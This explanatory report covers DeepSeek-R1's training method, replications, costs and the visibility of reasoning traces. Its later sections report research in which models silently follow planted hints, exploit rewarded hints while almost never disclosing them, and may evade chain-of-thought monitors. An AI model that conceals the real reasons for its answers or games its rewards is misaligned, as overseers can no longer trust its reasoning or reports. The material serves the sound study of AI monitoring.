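Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0. (The reward for format makes no difference if all 16 have the right format.) The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$, so

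$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx +1.73 \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{0 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx -0.58$$

Training then changes the weights to make the four correct answers more probable and the 12 wrong ones less. If only one answer had been correct, its advantage would have been +3.87, so a rare correct answer has a large effect. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

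The full objective also limits how far the model can move:

$$J = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_i\Big]$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. The clip function removes any benefit from raising a good answer's $\rho_i$ above $1+\varepsilon$. DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, so a correct answer could become 11 times as probable before the limit took effect. $D_i$ penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps, and $\beta$ sets the size of that penalty.

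An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model of about the same size to predict the reward from an unfinished answer. This is hard when a reasoning model may change its conclusion a thousand tokens later. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it doesn't need the second model. In DeepSeek's comparison on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did much worse than GRPO with a common default setting but came close after tuning.

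Both methods need a base model that sometimes gets the answer right. Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, makes this point in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 is

$$1-(1-p)^{16}$$

V3-Base began with an average score of 15.6% on AIME 2024. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, it has a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. If it solves the problem only once in a thousand attempts, that chance falls to 1.6%, and nearly all the computing time spent on the problem is wasted. DeepSeek saw no meaningful improvement on AIME in its early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and it advises others to start with larger ones.

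### What DeepSeek published and what it kept

| | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | R1, R1-Zero and six smaller models trained on R1's data | Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3 |
| Code | Code for running the models | Code for training them |
| Data | Subjects, approximate numbers, some of the prompts used to create it and a few examples | The base model's training text, and the full sets of problems and worked answers |

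The January 2025 version of the paper left out most of the training settings. The revised version includes learning rates, group sizes, length limits and numbers of steps, which makes the training much easier to imitate. It also says that DeepSeek is releasing the data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the address given is a placeholder, "xxx".

The written description has gaps that the data would fill. For example, someone following the paper would not know how many questions to collect to train R1-Zero. The model trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or 332,800 in total, which DeepSeek describes as 1.6 passes through the data. That implies a set of about 208,000 questions, but the reasoning questions listed in the paper add up to only about 88,000. R1-Zero may have used a larger set than the one described, or one of the figures may be wrong.

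Stanford CRFM gives DeepSeek credit for explaining where its synthetic data came from and why it made that data, but none for explaining how it processed its data. A review in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, which its author discusses in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, also faults the study for opaque training data and for being hard to reproduce.

### Copying R1's answers

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys the attempts that followed. They fall into two groups, and only one tries to repeat what DeepSeek did to make R1-Zero.

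Teams in the other group collected reasoning traces from R1 and fine-tuned smaller models on them. DeepSeek had made its small "R1" models the same way, using its 800,000 examples, so these projects replicate the small models, not R1 itself. Most started from versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The table gives their scores on AIME 2024, by the size of the starting model.

| Project | Training examples | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
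|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own | 800,000 | 55.5 | 72.6 |
| AM | 1.4 million | – | 72.7 |
| Light-R1 | 79,000 | – | 73.0 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 31.3 | 68.0 |
| Open-R1 | 94,000 | 36.7 | – |
| LIMO | 817 | – | 57.1 |
| s1K-1.1 | 1,000 | – | 56.7 |

Two projects matched DeepSeek with public data at 32 billion parameters, but Open-R1, a Hugging Face project, fell short at 7 billion. It used R1 to write two to four solutions for each of 220,000 mathematics problems and got its best results from a subset of 94,000. The Open-R1 model in the survey scored 19 points lower than DeepSeek's on AIME 2024, but only about two points lower on MATH-500 (90.6 against 92.8).

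The MATH-500 result is weaker evidence than it looks. The Light-R1 team found that several public datasets, including Open-R1's and OpenThoughts', contained some MATH-500 questions. Only the Light-R1 and LIMO reports mention properly checking their fine-tuning data for test questions. Outsiders could find this overlap because the projects had published their data, but they cannot search DeepSeek's data in the same way.

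LIMO trained a Qwen model on 817 examples and got most of the way to the score that DeepSeek reached with 800,000. The 817 examples can't have taught the model much mathematics, so it presumably knew most of what it needed already and learned mainly to write longer and more careful solutions.

### Repeating the reinforcement learning

The second group of projects trained models by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. DeepSeek had run the same experiment on Qwen2.5-32B, so outsiders can compare their results directly with DeepSeek's.

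| Model | Starting model | Method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | V3-Base (671 billion parameters) | GRPO | 77.9 |
| DeepSeek's 32B experiment | Qwen2.5-32B | GRPO | 47.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B | PPO | 48.1 |
| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | Modified GRPO | 50.0 |
| VAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | Modified PPO | 60.4 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | MiMo-7B | Modified GRPO | 56.4 |
| SimpleRL-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | PPO | 36.7 |

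Three outside teams matched or beat DeepSeek's score from the same starting model. This is the best confirmation of the method, since they wrote their own code and assembled their own problems. One of them, Open-Reasoner-Zero, used ordinary PPO instead of GRPO, so GRPO is convenient but not necessary for the training to work.

Other parts of DeepSeek's recipe seem optional. Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO and MiMo left out the penalty for drifting from a reference model and still did well, although Light-R1 kept it and also improved. In Open-Reasoner-Zero's training, the reward for correct format reached its maximum within about 60 steps, and a good prompt may make this reward unnecessary.

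DeepSeek was probably too pessimistic about reinforcement learning for small models. It concluded that they learn much better from a stronger model's answers, and its own 32B results support this, with scores of 72.6 for training on those answers and 47.0 for reinforcement learning. But VAPO roughly halved that gap, and Xiaomi's MiMo, with 7 billion parameters, scored slightly higher than DeepSeek's 7B model trained on R1's answers. MiMo had a different base model, which may account for much of its score.

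None of these teams came near R1-Zero's score of 77.9 when starting from an ordinary base model. R1-Zero's base model was about 20 times as large as Qwen2.5-32B, which could easily explain the gap. Skywork-OR1 reached 79.7, almost exactly R1's score, but it started from DeepSeek's 32B model, which had already been trained on R1's answers. The survey includes no attempt to repeat the training at full size, so it provides no direct check on the 77.9.

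The training code could help explain why R1-Zero's traces grew longer, which is still an open question. DeepSeek presents the growth as a sign that the model learned to spend more time on reasoning. But a common implementation of GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer, so a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets. As a result, training discourages long mistakes less. Zhang and colleagues report that a project called Dr. GRPO removed this averaging and used fewer tokens without losing accuracy. The averaging could also explain some of the growth in R1-Zero's traces. The formula in DeepSeek's paper doesn't include it, but outsiders can't check whether the code matches.

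### What the training cost

DeepSeek puts the cost of the reasoning stages at $294,000. It assumes a rental price of $2 an hour for each of its H800 chips:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Training R1-Zero used 512 chips for 198 hours, just over eight days. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gives the cost of the model as $300,000 in its subheading, but the article also gives a cost of about $6 million for the base model. The reasoning stages therefore account for less than 5% of the combined $6.3 million.

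The $294,000 also leaves out salaries, annotators and the work of finding a method that succeeded, none of which has an entry in the table. DeepSeek first ran experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model using other chips. It also tried and abandoned two approaches, one that rewarded individual reasoning steps and another that searched through possible solutions as a chess program does.

The $294,000 figure is still useful to someone who wants to repeat the training, because V3-Base is available to download and a laboratory wouldn't have to pay for the base model again. A well-funded university group could afford one attempt, but it would have to assemble its own data and write its own training code, and a first attempt might well fail.

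### Whether R1 learned from OpenAI's models

In January 2025, media reports suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. If it did, R1's low cost would be less impressive, since OpenAI would have done part of the work, and a team following the published method would be missing some of the training data.

DeepSeek told *Nature*'s reviewers that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that V3-Base had taken in AI-generated text because it was trained on the web. *DeepSeek-R1* states that some of the web pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", but that DeepSeek did not add any on purpose in the final phase of the base model's training.

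The dates support part of this account. V3-Base's training data ran to July 2024, and OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, that September. If the July date is right, the data could have included ordinary ChatGPT answers but not answers from o1. DeepSeek also ran a control experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, released in August 2024. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-trained version. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a model a great deal even if the model was never trained on a reasoning model's output.

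The control experiment can't show what was in R1's own fine-tuning data. DeepSeek says the reasoning examples came from its own models, but it also reused some of V3's fine-tuning examples for other tasks, and outsiders can't inspect either set. Having the weights doesn't solve this, because they don't come with a list of the training texts.

In September 2025, Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that DeepSeek's rebuttal was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the reviewers, told the magazine he could not be completely sure, but thought the replications showed that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough without OpenAI's examples.

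Tunstall's argument is reasonable, but it shows only that DeepSeek didn't need to copy, and the company could have done so anyway. Most of the replications also started from Qwen2.5, whose training data is not public either and may include text from OpenAI's models. The projects that fine-tuned on R1's traces provide no evidence either way, since their models would have inherited anything R1 had copied. DeepSeek's account is plausible and fits the available evidence, but nobody outside the company can confirm it.

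### Fully open models

Anyone could search a fully open model's training data for OpenAI's output. OLMo and Instella are fully open, as is Apertus, which a Swiss public consortium developed.

Researchers can do at least three things with these models that they can't do with R1:

- **Search the training text.** They can look for test questions, including paraphrased ones, and for passages that other models wrote.
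- **Trace an ability to its source.** Instella's practice on variations of GSM8K problems is an example.
- **Change one thing and train again.** They could remove all AI-written text, for example, and see whether the model became worse at mathematics. Nobody can run this experiment on V3-Base without DeepSeek's data.

Many of the projects that repeated R1-Zero's training on Qwen models published the problems they used for reinforcement learning, but the company that made the base models did not release their training data. If a score rises after reinforcement learning, outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the gain came from new learning and how much from text the model had already memorized.

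Fully open models score lower than the best models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index in early December 2026, was 31 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. It is not fully open, because Moonshot AI has not released its training data, so the best fully open model on the index must be further behind. The gap is probably much larger, because fully open models tend to be small. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and Instella has about 3 billion, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

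Instella is more useful than Kimi K3 for studying how training data affects reasoning, although few people would choose it over Kimi K3 to write software. Its small size is an advantage for such research because a university can afford to retrain it.

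## Reasoning traces: what users see and what experiments show

Outsiders can't repeat all of DeepSeek-R1's training, but anyone can read the reasoning trace it writes before an answer. Most proprietary models now show only a summary of the trace, or nothing. A full trace makes it easier to find where a model went wrong, but it is less reliable as an explanation of the answer, because models often leave out something that changed their answer.

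### A trace as text

A model writes its reasoning trace the same way as its answer, one token at a time, and special markers separate the two. DeepSeek's notes on the text format of its V4 models, for example, describe how the software joins the system prompt, the user's question and several markers into one string. The string ends with a marker that opens the reasoning, and the model continues from there.

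Suppose someone asks how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:05. In this invented example, the model might write:

> I need the time from 9:40 to 11:05. Subtracting, 11.05 − 9.40 = 1.65, so 1 hour 65 minutes. Wait, that can't be right, because an hour has only 60 minutes. Let me count forward instead. From 9:40 to 10:40 is 1 hour, and from 10:40 to 11:05 is 25 minutes. So it takes 1 hour 25 minutes.

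It would then write a marker that closes the reasoning, followed by the answer, "The journey takes 1 hour 25 minutes." A program uses the marker to put the reasoning and the answer in separate fields. A summary of this trace might mention only that the model counted forward from the departure time, which would be accurate but would leave out the mistake.

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss labels its reasoning "analysis" and its answer "final", according to the blog post *What Is Reasoning*. The effort setting is also text, a line in the system prompt such as "Reasoning: low", which the model has learned in training to respond to. The program DwarfStar switches off reasoning in DeepSeek's model by writing the end-of-reasoning marker itself, so the model goes straight to the answer.

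### What each provider returns

DeepSeek's API returns V4 Pro's whole trace in a field next to the answer. In an example from DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, a user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. According to the trace, the model needs tomorrow's date before it can call the weather tool, so a developer can see why it looked up the date first.

OpenAI withholds GPT-6.2 Astra's raw trace but provides a summary if the developer asks for one, and Google does the same for its Gemini 3 models. No setting returns Claude's raw trace, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. SpaceXSI, which develops Grok, offers summaries for Grok 4.7, according to its *Reasoning*.

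| Company | Model | What the API returns in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | Full trace |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss (open-weight) | Full trace |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | Summary on request |
| Google | Gemini 3 series | Summary on request |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 | Summary on request, otherwise an empty field |
| SpaceXSI | Grok 4.7 | Summary |

OpenAI is in the table twice because its policy on showing reasoning depends on whether the model's weights are public. A user in the forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text* noted that gpt-oss gives full access to the reasoning text. OpenAI could hardly prevent this, since people can run gpt-oss on their own machines, where their own software separates the trace from the answer.

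Summaries vary in how much of the reasoning they keep. SpaceXSI's sample is about a projectile launched at 30 metres per second from a 45-metre cliff. It includes the arithmetic, $v^2 = 900 + 2 \times 10 \times 45 = 1{,}800$, so a reader can check the final speed of 42.4 metres per second. OpenAI's sample summary, for the question "What is the capital of France?", is mostly about style. It covers whether to hint at the charm of Paris, and then the decision to keep the answer short.

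A different model writes the summaries of Claude's reasoning. If a summary contains a mistake, a reader can't tell whether Claude made it while reasoning or the other model made it while summarising.

Customers of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic pay for the full reasoning trace, however little of it they see. OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI report how many reasoning tokens a request used, so testers can compare how much these companies' models reason, but they can't compare the reasoning itself.

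### From o1 to encrypted traces

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning trace when it released the model in September 2024. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, say this kept outside researchers from studying reasoning models in any depth. They describe R1, released four months later, as the first highly capable reasoning model whose trace users could read.

For a few months, other companies also showed more of their models' reasoning. In February 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a fuller display of o3-mini's reasoning, though still not the raw trace. Users could access raw traces for Grok 3 Mini, released that April, according to Box's *xAI Grok 3 Mini Beta model card*. Google showed Gemini 2.5 Pro's full trace in AI Studio, its website for developers.

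Google replaced that trace with a summary in May 2025. It had removed raw traces from its API some months earlier, so AI Studio was the last place where developers could read them.

Anthropic's models also show less of their reasoning by default than they used to. Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models return a summary unless the developer turns it off. From Opus 4.7 on, the reasoning field is empty unless the developer asks for a summary.

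Along with the summary or empty field, Anthropic returns an encrypted copy of the full trace, called a thinking block. The developer can't read it but sends it back with the next request so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning. Since 2026, the API has checked that the system prompt, the tools and the earlier messages are the same as when Claude wrote the block. If any of these have changed, the request fails unless the developer has chosen to have the affected blocks removed.

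The rule applies to every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*. For Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026. OpenAI has a similar rule for GPT-6.2 and later models. Its API drops a piece of reasoning if someone has edited the conversation before it.

These rules can affect comparisons between models. Many harnesses shorten long conversations by replacing old messages with a summary, as Moonshot AI's did when it tested Kimi K3 on web research. Anthropic thinks this practice is probably the most common reason developers will have to change their software. Testers who leave theirs unchanged and let the API drop the blocks will be testing Claude without its earlier reasoning, and may get a lower score or a higher bill. Anthropic offers its own tool for shortening conversations,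 but testers who use it give Claude a different harness from the other models.

### Why companies hide traces

Anthropic and OpenAI say they hide their models' reasoning mainly to stop others from distilling the models. Anthropic says that distillers use thousands of fake accounts and often edit earlier turns of a conversation to get at the hidden reasoning. It also says that a model trained this way can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development. OpenAI describes its rules for dropping reasoning as a safeguard against distillation.

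The companies have good reason to worry about rivals collecting their models' reasoning traces. The projects that copied R1 found that training on 1,000 traces can be enough to give a medium-sized model a respectable score in competition mathematics.

Hiding traces also protects revenue, whether or not it prevents misuse. VentureBeat calls the practice a competitive moat. Anthropic would have much the same policy if it cared only about safety or only about money, so the policy is little evidence of which matters more to the company.

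DeepSeek, by contrast, told customers in its 2025 API guide that they could "view, display, and distill" R1's trace, according to a copy of the documentation. This made commercial sense because DeepSeek was publishing the weights anyway, so anyone could generate as many traces as they liked.

Google gave a different reason when it switched to summaries. Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, replied to complaints in *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum. He said that very few people read the full trace in the Gemini app and that leaving it out made a better product. He called the summary "purely cosmetic", because the model still reasons in full before it answers.

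That is a good argument for the app, where users may not want to scroll past a long trace, but it doesn't explain why developers who want the trace can't have it. Kilpatrick accepted that these developers had a valid argument, and wrote that access to raw thoughts could become a "critical requirement" as models do more of their work while reasoning. More than a year later, Google's API still offers only summaries.

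### What developers lose

Developers complained mainly about debugging. According to VentureBeat, one told Google that it was impossible to diagnose problems accurately without the raw trace. Another had to guess why the model had failed and kept trying fixes that didn't work. Others had used traces to improve agents, which can go wrong at any step.

Suppose the model in the train example had answered "1 hour 65 minutes". A developer with the trace would see that the model had subtracted the times as if they were decimals, and could tell it to convert them to minutes first. A summary that mentioned only a subtraction would help much less.

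Google recommends that developers read its reasoning summaries when an answer isn't what they expected. This works if the summary includes the step that went wrong. But summaries are meant to preserve the main ideas, and the mistake is often in a detail they may leave out.

The API also sometimes fails to return a summary. Developers on OpenAI's forum reported in *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* that o3 often returned no summary even when they requested one. According to the reply, OpenAI knew about this and expected it under some conditions, particularly when the request included tools. Developers also had to verify their organisation before they could get summaries. In 2026, JD42 reported in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* that the "concise" setting had begun to return nothing.

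### How DeepSeek shaped R1's trace

R1's visible trace is not an untouched record either. DeepSeek trained the model to write traces that people would find pleasant to read.

R1's reward for keeping to one language, which DeepSeek added because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese, was a simple fraction:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the trace}}$$

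When DeepSeek trained R1, a correct answer earned 1 point for accuracy. DeepSeek added a language reward equal to the share of words in the trace that were in the language of the user's question, so if the question was in English, a trace that was 80% English earned another 0.8 points. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the language reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the more readable traces.

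The effect on training could be larger than it looks from these numbers, because GRPO, DeepSeek's training method, divides differences in reward by their spread within each group of 16 answers. If all 16 answers are correct and in the right format, their rewards differ only because of language. Dividing by the spread then enlarges those differences, however small, until they count as much as the difference between right and wrong answers does in other groups.

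DeepSeek also made R1's reasoning traces more conversational by fine-tuning the model on rewritten traces. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek made the change because users find such traces more engaging, but it warns that they may inspire "unwarranted trust". It says the vivid style mostly reflects its own engineering and is not a sign of human-like intelligence.

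"Wait" and "Hmm" in an R1 trace are weak evidence of what the model is doing, because a reader can't tell which instances come from the reward for correct answers and which from the rewritten examples it was trained on. R1-Zero learned to write "wait" before reconsidering a step, without anyone teaching it to, so the habit isn't only stylistic.

DeepSeek also used a safety reward to discourage harmful content. It based this reward on both the trace and the final answer, but based the helpfulness reward on the final answer alone. Scoring the trace for safety makes sense for a product that shows it to users. It also means that training could discourage R1 from writing something harmful in its trace without necessarily changing what it did.

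### What R1's traces look like

Marjanović and colleagues examined R1's traces on tasks ranging from mathematics to moral questions and found a consistent structure. R1 restates the goal, breaks the problem into parts and reaches a provisional answer. It then goes back over the problem, often several times, before settling on a final answer.

R1 often tries a new way of setting up the problem in its early passes, but in later ones it tends to repeat approaches it has already tried, which the researchers call rumination. A long trace is therefore not necessarily thorough, because five checks of the same calculation are less useful than one check by a different method.

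They also found that each mathematics problem has a "sweet spot", a range of trace lengths in which R1 is most accurate. Much longer traces are substantially less accurate. The extra reasoning may not be the cause, since a model that goes wrong early may write more because it can't find a consistent answer. But when the team limited the number of tokens, R1 cost much less to run and was only slightly less accurate, which suggests that much of the text was unnecessary. R1 could not reliably keep to a limit stated in the prompt.

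Some of the findings would be hard to reach from answers alone. R1 reasoned for much longer about moral and cultural questions in English than in Chinese, and its answers expressed different values in the two languages. It wrote longer traces for sentences that people find hard to parse, which resembles human behavior, but it also kept repeating its reasoning over sentences that people find easy.

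The team later looked at two other open-weight models, Qwen3 and gpt-oss. Qwen3 reasoned much as R1 did, while gpt-oss reasoned very differently. All three had a length of reasoning at which they performed best. Outsiders can't do this kind of study on a model whose provider returns only summaries, because a summariser would probably remove most of the repetition they want to measure.

### The hint experiment

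None of this establishes whether a trace includes the real reasons for an answer. Researchers test that by slipping a clue into a question and checking whether the model mentions it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
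3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to that option.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose traces acknowledge the hint:

$$F = \frac{\text{switched answers with an acknowledgement}}{\text{all switched answers}}$$

If a hint changes 100 answers and 40 of those reasoning traces mention the hint, the disclosure rate is 40%. The other 60 traces typically present the wrong option as if it followed from the question.

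Researchers at Anthropic ran this experiment in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. DeepSeek-R1, the open-weight model, did better, but two models are far too few for a conclusion about open and proprietary models in general. At either rate, a reader who relied on the model's trace would usually have missed the hint.

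The same researchers trained models in settings where using a hint earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. This result is more worrying than the 25% figure because companies reward reasoning models for correct answers during training, and a model may find other shortcuts to those rewards.

### Twelve more models

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models, using 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond and six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The five kinds of text hint changed 10,276 answers. The sixth kind, which moved the wrong option to the top of the list, changed very few.

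Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace relied on the hint. A second method searched for telltale phrases, such as "the professor said", and sent only the unclear cases to three other AI judges. The table gives both faithfulness rates for eight of the models. The last two columns show how often a simpler keyword search found the hint in the trace and in the final answer.

| Model | Judged by Claude (%) | Phrases, then judges (%) | Hint in trace (%) | Hint in answer (%) |
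|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9 | 97.6 | 97.8 | 5.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.9 | 94.7 | 93.0 | 0.0 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0 | 71.9 | 89.6 | 1.3 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3 | 96.0 | 97.8 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | 94.8 | 95.5 | 72.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1 | 91.2 | 93.8 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 79.9 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7 | 37.1 | 59.5 | 29.8 |

Young describes all 12 models as open-weight, but lists the size of ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash as undisclosed. That would be strange for an open-weight model, because anyone could download the weights and count them. Excluding Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate is 56.3%, for QwQ-32B.

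Size did not predict faithfulness. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but their faithfulness rates are 25 points apart. Young thinks training matters more, though a study of 12 finished models that differ in many ways can't isolate the effect of training.

R1's rate of 74.8% is almost twice the 39% that Anthropic's researchers found. Young suggests three reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the judge defined acknowledgement more broadly, and the host may have been serving a later version of R1. Researchers who use someone else's endpoint can't always be sure which version they are testing. Whatever the cause, Young's 74.8% for R1 and the earlier 25% for Claude don't show that R1 is three times as faithful.

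The choice of judge also changes the ranking. Qwen3.5-27B is seventh of the 12 according to Claude and first by the other method. The two methods disagree most about the professor hint:

| Hint | Answers changed | Judged by Claude (%) | Phrases, then judges (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Tags in the question contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
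| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone got this answer from a database without permission | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

A model might write that the professor suggests C, then argue for C on other grounds. The phrase search counts that as faithful, but a judge who asks whether the argument depended on the professor's suggestion may not. Neither verdict is obviously wrong, because the mention is enough for someone who only wants to know that the hint was there, but not for someone who wants the real reason for the answer.

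Some answers also change by chance, and those traces count as unfaithful even though there was nothing to acknowledge. Young asked each question without a hint only once, so it is unclear how often this happened. Moving the wrong option to the top changed 186 answers in about 6,000 runs. If chance produced a similar number of changes for every hint, it would barely affect the result for the professor hint but could account for more than a quarter of the 650 changes in the first row. The 35.5% rate is therefore probably a little too low.

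### What the final answer leaves out

Across the 12 models, the keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, it found the hint in 93% of traces and in none of the final answers, so someone who saw only the answers would not have learned that a hint had influenced them.

Young interprets this as models suppressing in their answers what they recognise in their traces. A more innocent explanation for at least some of it is that the prompt asked for one option from a multiple-choice list, so a short answer without the reasoning was reasonable.

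Either way, the difference is a strong argument for making traces available. Young did not test summaries of traces. A summary would be nearly as useful as the full trace for this purpose if it kept the mention of the hint, but no more useful than the answer if it kept only the argument for the chosen option. A provider has both the traces and the summaries, so it could easily measure how often the mention is kept.

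### Whether models can control their traces

Omissions may be an accident of how models learn to write traces. A model that could deliberately hide its reasons would be more dangerous, especially if it could tell that someone was monitoring it.

In 2026, OpenAI tested a related ability with more than 13,000 tasks, which it describes in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. Each task combines a benchmark problem with an instruction about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid a certain word or end each sentence with a given word. The score is the share of traces that follow the instruction.

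All 13 models did poorly, scoring between 0.1% and 15.4%. Models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the rule, then kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised the scores only slightly.

Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control than smaller ones. Longer reasoning and further training both reduced it. In one small version of the fully open OLMo, control fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning.

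These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to monitor models by reading their traces. But a model that is bad at writing in lowercase, which requires departing from its usual style throughout, might be better at concealing a plan, which may require only leaving out a sentence. OpenAI acknowledges that its tasks are a stand-in for the real danger and could make models' control over their traces look higher or lower than it is.

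A model doesn't need this kind of control for its trace to be incomplete. In Young's study, Claude judged that DeepSeek-R1 left out the hint in a quarter of cases, although nobody had told it to hide anything.

### What a visible trace is worth

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for *Nature*, doubts that traces should be called reasoning. He told VentureBeat that R1 produced 30 pages of "pseudo-English" on a simple planning problem. In several experiments, models trained on false traces with correct final answers learned to solve problems as well as models trained on good traces. Reinforcement learning usually checks only the answer, so the text before it need not accurately describe how the model reached it.

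On this view, a readable trace can be worse than none because it leads people to trust an answer for reasons that had nothing to do with how the model reached it. For example, someone checking a medical or legal question with a model might accept a wrong answer because the trace looks careful. DeepSeek has warned about the same risk of unwarranted trust.

Bowen Baker and colleagues, whose argument Young summarises, take the opposing view that a trace can be highly informative for monitoring even when it doesn't exactly match the calculation inside the model. A developer who finds a wrong subtraction in a trace has an error worth fixing. If a monitor detects a plan to cheat, that is a reason to stop the model, even if the trace omits other cheating.

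A monitor is more likely to catch a model using shortcuts if it reads more traces. If the model mentions its shortcuts 25% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, someone who reads one trace in which it uses a shortcut will probably miss it, but someone who reads ten has a 94% chance of catching it ($1 - 0.75^{10}$). At the 2% rate that Anthropic's researchers found after training models to exploit hints, the chance is only 18%. Both figures assume that the omissions are independent, which they often aren't, because some models rarely mention certain hints. Step-3.5-Flash, for example, acknowledged the claim about its own earlier answer only 14% of the time.

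Traces are therefore much better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. They are useful to a developer looking for a bug or a company monitoring thousands of agents. A user who wants to know whether a particular answer is sound should check it by other means, and a company shouldn't treat clean traces as proof that a model is safe.

There is also a reasonable argument for hiding traces that is unrelated to distillation. A company that shows them to customers has a reason to make them tidy and inoffensive, as DeepSeek did with its rewards for language and safety. Training the trace directly could teach a model to write acceptable text while it does something else. OpenAI lists such training among the things that could make monitoring fail, and says it is committed to not using it on the traces of its most advanced models.

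Anyone can inspect DeepSeek's trace, but it has been through that training. OpenAI says its own trace has not, but only the company can read it in full. Researchers would ideally have a publicly readable trace that had not been through such training. R1-Zero comes close, since its weights are public and DeepSeek did not train it to write readable traces, but its traces are hard to follow.

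## Auditing the weights and running models locally

A reasoning trace is text that a model has learned to write, and it can leave out what changed the answer. Someone with the weights can examine and alter the model's calculation directly. Researchers have used this access to find out whether DeepSeek-R1's political censorship comes from the model itself or from DeepSeek's service. Having the weights also lets a hospital or a hobbyist run a model without sending data to anyone, although the best open-weight models are too big for most people's hardware.

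### What the weights allow

An auditor with the weights can read the probability a model assigns to every possible next token. Michaelov and colleagues mention medical diagnosis as a case where this matters, because a model prompted for its confidence may write a number that doesn't match the probability it assigned.

The auditor can also record the activations, the numbers a model calculates on the way from the question to those probabilities. The auditor can change some of them while the model runs to see whether they affect the answer, or train the model further to see how many examples it takes to create or remove a behaviour.

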